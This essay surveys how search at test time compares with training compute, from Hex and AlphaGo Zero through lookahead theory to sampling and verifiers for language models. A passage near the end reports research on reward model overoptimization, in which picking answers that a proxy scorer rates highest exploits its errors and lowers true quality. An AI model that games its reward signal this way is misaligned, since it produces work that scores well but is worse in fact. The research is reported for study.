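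Jones suggests that each Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, and that whichever program picks the better strategy wins. He says the match between this model and the results may be a coincidence, and nothing in the experiment tests the explanation directly. The model also assumes that a player always recognises its own best strategy, so it leaves out the difficulty of checking.

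One can convert AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo points into training compute using a slope that relates the two, but the result depends heavily on the slope, and Jones gives two. Elo ratings can mislead when programs beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so he also rated every program by playing it against a single strong opponent. These ratings were noisier but showed the same pattern.

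| Elo per tenfold training compute | Where the slope comes from | Training multiplier for 2,130 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Toy model of random numbers | 210,000 |
| 426 | Brown's estimate, worked backwards | 100,000 |
| 500 | Jones's main measurement in Hex | 18,000 |
| 600 | Jones's check against one strong opponent | 3,500 |

Brown's estimate is within the range, towards the high end. But the two slopes that Jones measured differ by only a fifth, while their multipliers differ by a factor of five, so for a gap this wide a small error in the slope produces a large error in the multiplier. The slope for Go may also differ from the slope for Hex, since Jones's largest board has 81 cells and a Go board has 361 points.

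### Why the multiplier looks so large

A multiplier of thousands is compatible with an exchange rate near one to one because a bare network uses very little computation per move, evaluating only one position. AlphaGo Zero's training searches took about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 simulations, so five seconds allowed roughly 20,000 simulations, or perhaps half that with the larger final network. Search therefore increased the computation per move by a factor of 10,000 to 20,000.

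By Jones's Hex figures, that much more search should improve play as much as about 2,500 to 4,500 times more training, or by 1,700 to 1,800 Elo. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 Elo. The estimate from Hex, a small board game, is thus within about 20% of the result in Go, which is good agreement for such different games and networks. This suggests that the gain in Go was about what one would expect from using vastly more computation per move.

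The bill is another matter. On the 9×9 board, a network big enough for perfect play takes about 500,000 arithmetic operations to evaluate a position. Suppose such a network has trained for 10^16 operations and searches 32 positions per move. Jones's exchange rate offers two ways of reaching the same higher rating:

- Train ten times longer. This costs a further 9 × 10^16 operations, once.
- Search 480 positions per move instead of 32. This costs a further 224 million operations at every move.

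The larger search takes less total compute than the extra training until the program has made about 400 million moves, which is about ten million full-length games. A program that plays a single match should therefore use the larger search. More training could be better for a system that serves millions of people every day, because the larger search uses extra compute every time and the training is done only once.

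Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and the near-even exchange rate surprised him. On reflection, he attributes the difference to what each has to optimise. Search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet, nearly all of which won't come up in any given game. This explains why a search that uses almost no compute next to a training run can improve a single move so much, but not why the rate is about fifteen to ten.

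### Where the gains flatten

Brown's multiplier describes a program that went from no search to a large search, so another 20,000-fold increase might not help as much. In Jones's tests of individual programs on the 9×9 board, strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The exchange rate describes the steep middle part, and a program near the top of its curve gains little from searching more.

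The gains level off partly because no program can improve on perfect play, which the best programs reach in 9×9 Hex. Chess programs may have little room left to improve as well. *Truth from Zero* estimates the rating of perfect chess by assuming that slightly randomised versions of the leading programs of 2017 could score at least 10 to 15% against any opponent. If so, perfect play was at most 300 to 380 Elo above those programs, and neither training nor search could have added more. There was more room in Go, where AlphaGo Zero finished more than 1,400 Elo above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. How much search appears to help in a game can therefore depend on how far the program was from perfect play when researchers measured it.

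### Taking search out of a program

Comparing AlphaGo Zero with its bare network doesn't isolate the effect of search, because search also produced the training data. AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, learned to predict the moves that its own search favoured, and DeepMind (2017) described the result as a system that becomes its own teacher. The bare network's 3,055 Elo therefore reflects the search done in 29 million training games, even though the network doesn't search during play. A network trained without search might have been much weaker, so the 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and its bare network may understate what search contributed overall.

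The comparison could also overstate the need for search during play. Silver and colleagues wanted a network that could run thousands of times in five seconds. Someone building a program to play without search could use a far larger network, since it would run only once per move. The bare network also chose moves from its policy alone, without using the value that the same network computes. The tournament shows how much AlphaGo Zero depended on its search, but it is much weaker evidence of how strong a program designed to play without search could be.

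In 2024 researchers trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to play chess without explicit search. They labelled the positions and legal moves from 10 million games with values from the chess engine Stockfish 16, which yielded 15 billion data points. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the value of each legal move. It solved difficult chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, a level only very strong human players achieve there.

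That result undermines the idea that strong play requires looking ahead at the moment of decision. It doesn't show that search is unnecessary, because the network learned from 15 billion labels produced by Stockfish, a search program. The researchers moved the search from play into training, so the trained network can play any number of games without repeating it. Its Lichess rating of 2,895 is not close to Stockfish's own strength, so the network acquired much of Stockfish's ability, but not all of it.

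Removing search from a finished program measures how much search adds to that particular network. The amount changes as the network improves. AlphaGo Zero without search, for example, was about as strong as AlphaGo Fan with it. Comparing search with training as uses of computation requires varying both, preferably with the best network for each budget. Of the three experiments, only Jones's comes near this standard, and he found that enough training can make search unnecessary on a 9×9 Hex board. This may not be practical in a game the size of Go, where his slope suggests it would take thousands of times as much computation as the original training run.

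## Theory of when looking ahead helps

Jones measured how much search helped in one small game. Predicting whether it will help elsewhere requires knowing how good the program's simulator and value function are. Dynamic programming, the mathematics of sequential decisions, has a standard result for the case where the simulator is exact and the value function is flawed.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose a program looks *h* steps ahead, scores the states it reaches, takes the first step of the best plan, and then plans afresh from the new state. If its value function is never wrong by more than *e*, its total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

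2 × g^h × e / (1 − g)

where *g* is the discount, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With *g* at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its face value. Dimitri Bertsekas, a specialist in dynamic programming, gives bounds of this kind in his textbooks.

The factor g^h appears because the simulator supplies the first *h* rewards exactly, so the value function has to estimate only the later rewards, which the discount has shrunk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves the single-step version, in which one step of exact lookahead multiplies the largest error by at most *g*. The proof compares two value functions on the same action, so the immediate rewards cancel and only the discounted difference between the later values remains. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) proves the same shrinkage for two-player games with a discount.

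The factor of 2 comes from comparing plans. The program can overrate a bad plan by up to g^h × e and underrate the best one by as much, so its choice can be worse than the best plan by up to twice that amount. It can make the same mistake at every later decision, so the discounted total can be up to 1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g) times the loss from one decision.

Suppose an invented task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, with *g* at 0.9, so that a perfect program collects at most 10. If the value function is wrong by up to 0.5, a program that looks one step ahead could lose up to 9 of the 10, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The possible loss falls to 3.5 at ten steps and 1.2 at twenty. In a task where later rewards count for more, with *g* at 0.99, a maximum of 100 and an error of 5, the bound on the loss exceeds that maximum until the program looks 230 steps ahead.

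The formula also gives a rough way to compare improving the value function with searching further ahead. With *g* at 0.9, halving the value function's error improves the bound about as much as looking seven steps further. If each step offers ten options, seven more steps make an exhaustive search ten million times larger. A policy that narrows the options to two, without discarding the best one, limits the increase to 128 times. Bertsekas (2022) notes in *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* that the further a program looks ahead, the less accurate its value function needs to be.

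### Games have no discount

A win in Go is worth the same after 100 moves as after 300, so the discount factor *g* is 1. Then g^h stays at 1 however far the program looks ahead, and 1 / (1 − g) is infinite. A much weaker guarantee still holds. If every estimate at the edge of the search is within *e* of the truth, the program's value for the current position is also within *e*, whether the search is one move deep or fifty. This guarantee improves only if the estimates get better or the search reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the result. The bound therefore can't explain AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo gain from search.

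A theorem that Ronald Howard published in 1960 comes closer to explaining when looking ahead helps. Suppose a program knows how well its current policy would do from every state, and in each state it picks the action that gives the best result if it follows that policy afterwards. The new policy is then at least as good in every state, and better in some unless the old one was already perfect. For a game that must end, the proof works backwards from the last move without discounting future rewards, as long as the opponent's strategy stays the same. AlphaZero roughly meets the theorem's condition, since its value function estimates the results of its own practice games.

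Bertsekas shows that choosing an action by lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent and taking the tangent's solution. Newton's method is very fast near the answer, and its speed depends little on the discount. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, cutting the error by a factor of 100 when the discount *g* is 0.99 takes 459 rounds of ordinary updating, while an algorithm made of Newton steps typically finishes in five to ten. This would explain why AlphaZero plays so much better than its network does alone, and why TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, succeeded by looking only one or two moves ahead and then simulating some further play.

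Bertsekas calls the fast convergence plausible under appropriate conditions, and says that several of his results still need rigorous proof. He also concludes, and repeats in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that how well such a program plays depends mostly on the search step and less on training. Experiments in games don't support this. Jones could replace search with training at a nearly even rate, and AlphaGo Zero's network without search played almost as well as an older program that searched.

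### When deeper search makes worse choices

Deeper search can make decisions worse, although a guarantee that doesn't improve with depth suggests that it at worst wastes time. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random.

This can happen in a simple invented game where every position offers two moves and a winning player always has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose an evaluation function mistakes won positions for lost ones 10% of the time, and lost for won equally often, with independent errors. In a lost position both moves lose, but the position looks won if the function misjudges either resulting position, which happens 19% of the time. Errors accumulate as the program works back towards the root. It misjudges the current position about 17% of the time if it evaluates positions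 two moves ahead, about 27% at four moves, and over a third of the time at six.

Some readers of Nau's work suggested that chess escapes the problem because its evaluation functions get more accurate near the end of a game. The experts he consulted disagreed, and chess evaluation functions were then notoriously inaccurate in the endgame. Nau tested the idea anyway in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), using a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If that square is a one, the player who moved last wins. The natural evaluation function counts the ones still on the board, and it becomes far more accurate as the board shrinks.

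Nau then filled the board differently. In his "incremental" version, each branch of the game tree adds or subtracts a point at random, and a final square is a one if the points along the path to it total more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar strength, as they do in chess. Both games have the same moves and evaluation function. For positions 14 moves from the end where one move wins and the other loses, Nau worked out how often a search picks the winning move.

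| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 or 14 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches 12 moves ahead does no better than a coin toss, even though its evaluations are much more accurate at that depth than at the start. Searching deeper overcomes this problem only when the search in effect reaches the end of the game. Nau's explanation is that the true values of neighbouring positions are independent there, so a strong position is no more likely than a weak one to lead to other strong positions. Independent values are different from independent errors, but both remove the regularity that search relies on in chess.

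Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that looking ahead does the most harm in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. This harm isn't widespread in real games, but it occurs in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. It can be a bigger problem in tasks without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem for route-finding programs.

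Those results concern the traditional chess method, not Monte Carlo tree search, where Silver and Hubert's team expected errors to cancel. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested an older version of Monte Carlo tree search, without a learned policy, on artificial games up to 50 moves deep. They varied the critical rate, the chance that a move other than the right one turns a win into a loss. When every such move lost, more simulations led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. A search could choose well after 100 simulations and badly after 10,000. At a critical rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

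They also prove that this can happen even when the program evaluates every position perfectly. If the search spreads its visits almost evenly, each move's average includes many replies that no sensible player would choose, and the averages of good and bad moves converge. The theorem applies only when the exploration constant is extremely large, above about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations, but their experiments showed the effect at much lower values.

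Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled have critical rates above 0.9, which makes it puzzling that chess programs gain so much from search. The critical rate is fixed in their artificial games, but in chess it varies from position to position. They also draw each evaluation at random, while a real evaluation function probably makes similar mistakes about similar positions, and these mistakes partly cancel when the program compares two moves.

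None of these studies used text. But a mathematical proof resembles a game with a high critical rate, because one false step can ruin it and a page with the false step looks much like the page without it. Unfinished proofs could therefore be harder to score than Go positions, which would make value models for text harder to train.

### When the simulator makes mistakes

The analysis so far assumes the program knows which state follows each action. A language model can be wrong about whether a step of reasoning is valid or how a customer will reply to a message. If each imagined step has a 95% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, a line of 10 steps is entirely right 60% of the time, a line of 20 steps 36% of the time, and a line of 50 steps 8% of the time. To get all 20 steps right 90% of the time, the model would need 99.5% accuracy per step.

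*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a more general version of this arithmetic. The error in the predicted state grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, but a plan's estimated value adds up the errors in every state along the way, so its error can grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 20 raises the limit on the value error from 45 to 190 times the error of a single step. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) combines simulator error and value error in one bound. Looking further ahead shrinks the part due to the value function and enlarges the part due to the simulator, so beyond some length more lookahead makes the guarantee worse.

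A chess program plays only the first move of its plan and searches again after the opponent's reply, so a mistake about the twentieth move often does no harm. In a 20-step proof, however, every step has to be right.

The other remedy is to detect mistakes and repair them. Suppose the model detects 80% of its wrong steps immediately, never rejects a correct one, and retries each rejected step with the same 95% chance of success. It then completes a 20-step line correctly 81% of the time instead of 36%, using about 4% more steps plus the computation needed for checking. Early repair matters even more for long lines. A model that detects every mistake immediately needs about 105 attempted steps on average to finish a correct 100-step line. If it could check only the finished line, it would need about 169 complete attempts on average, or nearly 17,000 steps, even with a perfect verifier.

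This calculation optimistically assumes that the model can tell right steps from wrong ones. If it rejected both equally often, each step it kept would still be right only 95% of the time. The calculation also assumes that each retry is independent of the last, but a model that misremembers a theorem may misremember it every time. Repair also works only on steps that the model can undo. Lightman describes o1 going back to fix its own steps, which suggests that language models can do this, but doesn't say how often they catch their mistakes.

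### Chains of thought as serial computation

Longer thinking could also help a language model that never considers a second option. A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so the network can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of successive steps for each token doesn't grow with the problem.

Some problems need more stages as they get longer. Suppose one of five cups hides a ball, and a list gives a thousand swaps of the cups. One can find the ball by following the swaps in order, or by combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Even the second method takes more rounds for a longer list. Repeated squaring seems even harder to shorten. One squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeats the process with that remainder, and nobody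 knows a general way to skip ahead.

Complexity theorists study the limits of computation using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in AC0. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed and whose size grows at most polynomially as the input gets longer. It excludes problems as simple as parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

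With a chain of thought of T steps, a transformer of this kind can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. The chain can record the output of one gate at a time, and later tokens can look up the results they need. For parity, the chain only has to record after each digit whether the running total is odd or even. In experiments, chains of thought greatly improved accuracy on combining permutations (the general form of the cup problem), repeated squaring and computing a circuit's output. The gain was largest for networks with few layers, as expected if the chain makes up for missing depth.

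A chain of thought has to be long enough to help. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps in the first case and about 1,000 in the second. With the shorter chain, a transformer still can't determine in general whether a route exists from one place to another in a network of one-way streets, assuming a conjecture about how much memory the problem needs. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

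This reason for thinking longer does not depend on evidence from poker or Go. According to Brown's second premise, the benefit comes from weighing options, but computing parity involves no options to weigh. The model follows a single chain of steps, without a value function to score it or a verifier to choose among answers. If 1,000 one-pass guesses at the parity of a long string are each right half the time, a vote among them is also right only half the time, but one careful chain gets the answer. In Sudoku, by contrast, making many guesses and checking each grid can work.

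Improvement from longer thinking therefore doesn't confirm the comparison between language models and games. The model may be weighing alternatives, or it may just have room to finish a calculation. The two overlap, because a tree search in Go also lets a network of fixed depth build on its earlier results. Brown's weak reading is compatible with both explanations, since it predicts large gains without specifying their source. The quantitative reading is less secure. If the gain comes from serial computation, it should stop growing once the chain is long enough for the problem, and the theory doesn't link its size to the gain from search in Go.

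### What the theorems leave to experiment

The results on chains of thought prove that suitable network parameters exist, but not that training finds them. They also assume that the network carries out every step correctly. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right would finish a 1,000-step chain without a mistake only 37% of the time. AC0 describes behavior as inputs grow without limit, so a network with dozens of layers may still solve many serial problems of everyday length in one pass. The theorem doesn't give the length at which the network starts to need a chain.

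The lookahead bound depends on the value function's largest error over all states, which nobody can measure for every half-written essay. It also depends on a discount, which has no obvious meaning for an essay. Researchers need experiments to find out how often models notice their own mistakes and what share of any gain comes from choosing between alternatives. They can study choice more or less on its own by sampling many separate answers to the same question, because the extra samples don't make any one chain of thought longer.

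## Experiments that sample many answers and pick one

Sampling many separate answers to a question and picking one is the simplest form of search a language model can do. It succeeds if at least one answer is right and the selection method picks a right one. The chance that at least one answer is right is called coverage. Selecting a right answer has turned out to be much harder than generating one.

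### Why a flawed verifier sets a ceiling

If each attempt is right with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n samples is right, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On a hard question where p is 1%, coverage reaches 63% at 100 samples and 99% at 500.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and about 5 of 500 samples are right. On average, it accepts 4.5 right answers and about 25 wrong ones, so a program that picks an accepted answer at random is right only about 15% of the time. With 5,000 samples, both numbers would be ten times larger and the 15% would stay the same. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, the program's accuracy would approach coverage (the share of problems with at least one right sample) as the number of samples grew, even though the verifier would still reject a tenth of the right answers.

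| Samples | Coverage | Success if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Success if it accepts no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 15% | 99% |

The ceiling depends on how the verifier's rate of false acceptances compares with p. When p is 30%, an answer that passes the same verifier is right 89% of the time, compared with 15% when p is 1%. To reach 90% when p is 1%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand. A verifier that works well on easy questions can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where sampling many answers is most attractive. If the verifier's mistakes were independent, checking every answer three times and keeping those that pass each check would raise the 15% to 98%. But a network that gives a bad argument a high score once will probably do it again.

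*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that the method is appealing because a program can keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one. For coding and reasoning, however, the available verifiers are mostly unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) and other language models, and both accept some wrong answers.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

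Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five sets of problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem, mostly from small open models, and coverage rose steadily on all five sets. Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

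In the 56% figure, a fault counts as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. Someone with a new fault to fix often has no such tests and would have to choose among the attempts some other way. The tests are also sometimes wrong. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave different results on different runs of the same code. Of 122 programming problems with known correct solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions.

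Sampling several answers can still be cheaper than asking a stronger model once. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, fixed 26.7% and cost $51.

Coverage can also make a model look more capable than it is. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students, the coverage of the tiny model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Coverage on MATH depends only on the final answer, which is often a short number, so a model that guesses 10,000 times will hit many answers by luck. Programs are harder to guess, and no Pythia model, including one 75 times larger, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. This fits Noam Brown's view that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps.

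Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage c was often roughly a × k^b, where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This "exponentiated power law" seems at odds with the arithmetic above, in which each extra sample on a single question shrinks the chance of failure by the same factor, a much faster decline than any power law. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, went from 100 to 10,000 samples on MATH, the share of unsolved problems fell only from 17.1% to 1.6%. If all the problems had been equally hard, 10,000 samples would have left practically none unsolved.

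*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power Laws?* (2025) addresses this puzzle by showing that averaging over problems of different difficulty is enough to produce a power law. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failure after n samples is then 1 / (n + 1), which is 9% after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Progress slows because sampling quickly solves the easy problems and leaves the harder ones. Llama's unsolved share fell even more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, which suggests that its success rates bunched up near zero. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mix of problems in the benchmark as well as on the model, so one can't carry it over to a different set of questions.

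Models of the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted along the sample axis. A weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a stronger model's samples to match its coverage. This resembles the exchange rate Jones found in Hex, but it applies only to coverage. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples. The team tried voting, a learned scorer and a combination of both to pick the final answer, but the largest accuracy gain from any of them over the same range was 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

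### Majority voting

Voting needs no verifier and can help a lot at first, but the gain levels off quickly. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. Its largest version scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per question and 50.3% with a vote over 64 answers, figures that Noam Brown uses in his slides. Voting over 64 answers already gave 97% of the accuracy of much larger votes on MATH.

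A version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters got 43.4% by voting over 256 samples, although the right answer was among the samples for 84.5% of the questions. Part of this gap comes from samples that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to questions where the vote had failed and only one sample had the right answer, and estimated that 30% of those solutions had faulty reasoning. After correcting for this, they estimated that more than 68% of the questions had a sample with the right answer and sound reasoning, which is still about 25 points above the voting score.

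When a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes only make that answer more certain to win, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves. *Best-of-∞* (2025) treats accuracy with infinitely many votes as a property of the model that one can estimate, which is the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. A few dozen samples usually identify that answer, and it takes more only when the top two answers are close. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single rival has 30%, a 64-sample vote picks the right one about 83% of the time, and a 400-sample vote about 99%.

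Accuracy can even rise and then fall as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses this pattern for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half. One answer per question gives 67.5% accuracy. A vote of five gives 70%, because the easy half improves faster than the hard half gets worse. With 101 votes accuracy falls to 58%, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added.

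*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that making the attempts more varied, for example by rewording the question, helps when a good verifier chooses the answer, because the verifier can pick out a right answer even if few attempts reach it. With a vote, variety helps only if it makes the right answer the most common one, and it can instead make a wrong answer the most common.

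### When the verifier is a network

The year before Minerva, OpenAI researchers had trained a network to choose among a model's answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second network to predict the label. On new problems, the language model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the second network scored highest.

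With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to making the model 30 times larger, but they warn that verifiers didn't help when there was little training data. Writing and checking 100 solutions with the small model also takes about seven times as much computation as writing one answer with the large one.

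Accuracy rose until the program ranked about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, a flawed verifier can only cause a plateau, because the program picks at random among the accepted answers. A program that picks the highest-scoring solution can do worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a high score. Accuracy improved when the highest-scoring solutions voted on the answer, with the top three to five voting out of 100 and the top 30 out of 3,200. A large model with a small verifier also beat a small model with a large verifier. The researchers suspect that the verifiers relied on coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

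A forecast by Cobbe's team also shows the risk of extrapolating from single answers. They estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K with one answer per problem. The next year, the largest Minerva model, with about 18,000 times fewer parameters, scored 78.5% by taking the most common of 40 sampled answers. With one answer per problem it scored 58.8%, only slightly more than the 56.5% of PaLM, the general model that Google had trained further on mathematics to make Minerva.

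Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline more closely. They used reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for the human judge, and smaller ones learned from its verdicts. The program sampled n answers and returned the one that a small model scored highest, and the researchers then looked up the large model's score for it. That score rose with n at first and later fell, following

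R = d × (α − β × d)

where R is the gain in the large model's score, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1) / n, and α and β are constants that depend on the small model. They fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

True quality declines slowly after its peak because d grows slowly with the number of samples, from 2.4 at 1,000 to 3.2 at 60,000. If the ideal number of samples were 100, a program that drew 10,000 would keep about three quarters of the largest possible gain, and it would take around five million to lose all of it. Larger reward models and those with more training data did better. The decline also suggests that the small models' errors were systematic. If the errors had been ordinary random noise, picking the highest-scoring answer would have improved true quality by less than the score indicated, but true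 quality would have kept rising with more samples.

This result has held up in newer work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judge and derived a law that accounts for the amount of preference data. The law fits their measurements closely. It still allows for performance to level off or fall when the program optimises too hard. Both studies used an artificial judge, and a network may exploit another network's mistakes differently from a person's.

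### Sampling against a larger model

The experiment closest to Jones's work on Hex is by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They asked whether it is better to use a given amount of computation to train a larger model or to run a smaller one for longer. The smaller model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the test was 500 questions from MATH. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model got each one right in 2,048 attempts.

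The smaller model could write separate answers, which a verifier then ranked, or revise its answer repeatedly with up to four earlier attempts in view. Asking models to correct themselves had done little in earlier studies, so Snell's team trained the model on series of wrong answers followed by a right one. The trained model still changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones at the next revision, so a vote or a verifier had to choose among the drafts. Overall, revising did slightly better than sampling separately. Revising alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of the two methods worked best on hard ones.

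The team also tried beam search, which scores partial solutions and continues only the best. It did well on moderately hard questions. On easy ones, more search lowered accuracy, apparently because the search found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, and some solutions were only one or two steps long. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress.

Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched or beat plain sampling with up to four times less computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reusing some of those samples to answer the question.

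The comparison with training used a model about 14 times larger, which takes 14 times as much computation to train and to run. If R is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it saw in training, the smaller model can spend 14 + 39 / R times its usual computation on each answer and still match the larger model's total for training and use. This allowance shrinks as people use the model more, because the extra computation for training the larger model is spread over more answers.

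| Tokens generated in use per training token (R) | Single answers the smaller model can afford per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 |
| 0.79 | about 63 |
| 22 | about 16 |

On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with extra computation usually won, especially when R was small. The larger model tended to win on hard questions or under heavy use. Snell's team concludes that training compute and test-time compute are not exchangeable one for one. Jones found a nearly constant exchange rate in Hex over the range he tested, but in these experiments the rate changes with the difficulty of the question. The quantitative reading of Noam Brown's argument is therefore hard even to state for language models, because a single multiplier would have to average over very different cases.

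The comparison also favours the smaller model. Snell's team had trained it to revise and check solutions to MATH problems, and the larger model had no such training. The larger model gave only one answer per question, while every program in Jones's main experiment searched. The larger model was also trained on no more text than the smaller one, although larger models generally make better use of more text. A model with some extra training and some extra sampling might have beaten both.

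### Whether the ceilings have moved

Letting different models vote may not avoid a single model's blind spots, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Accurate models did this more than weak ones. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. In a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions with ten options each, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 that all 37 models missed. On one of them, all 37 picked the same wrong option.

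In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models answered a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the study concludes that the models collectively know the answer. That conclusion is too strong for a multiple-choice test, because if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

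Model-based judges haven't clearly beaten voting either. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared several methods on mathematics and science questions, using both reasoning models and ordinary ones. Majority voting did better than picking the highest-scoring answer, revising answers in sequence, or combining the outputs of several models. Some of the expensive methods were run only once, so small differences may be noise. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) puts more computation into checking. It prompts a language model to go through a proof sentence by sentence, quote each one, redo doubtful algebra in small steps and compare the argument with other solutions. This could lower the rate of false acceptances, which matters most according to the arithmetic, but a careful judge can still make the same mistake that led to the answer.

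Researchers have made clearer progress on reducing computation. In a vote over 64 answers, the program finishes every answer even when the first ten agree. Several hand-written rules stop early or drop unpromising attempts. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (2026) describes such rules as paths through a space with two dimensions, the number of attempts and how far to develop each one. It introduces AutoTTS, a system that searches this space automatically. The researchers generate and store many attempts in advance. A coding agent then writes a rule for allocating computation, tests it on the stored attempts, reads the logs and writes a better one. The agent can try thousands of rules with little computation because the language model doesn't have to run again for each test.

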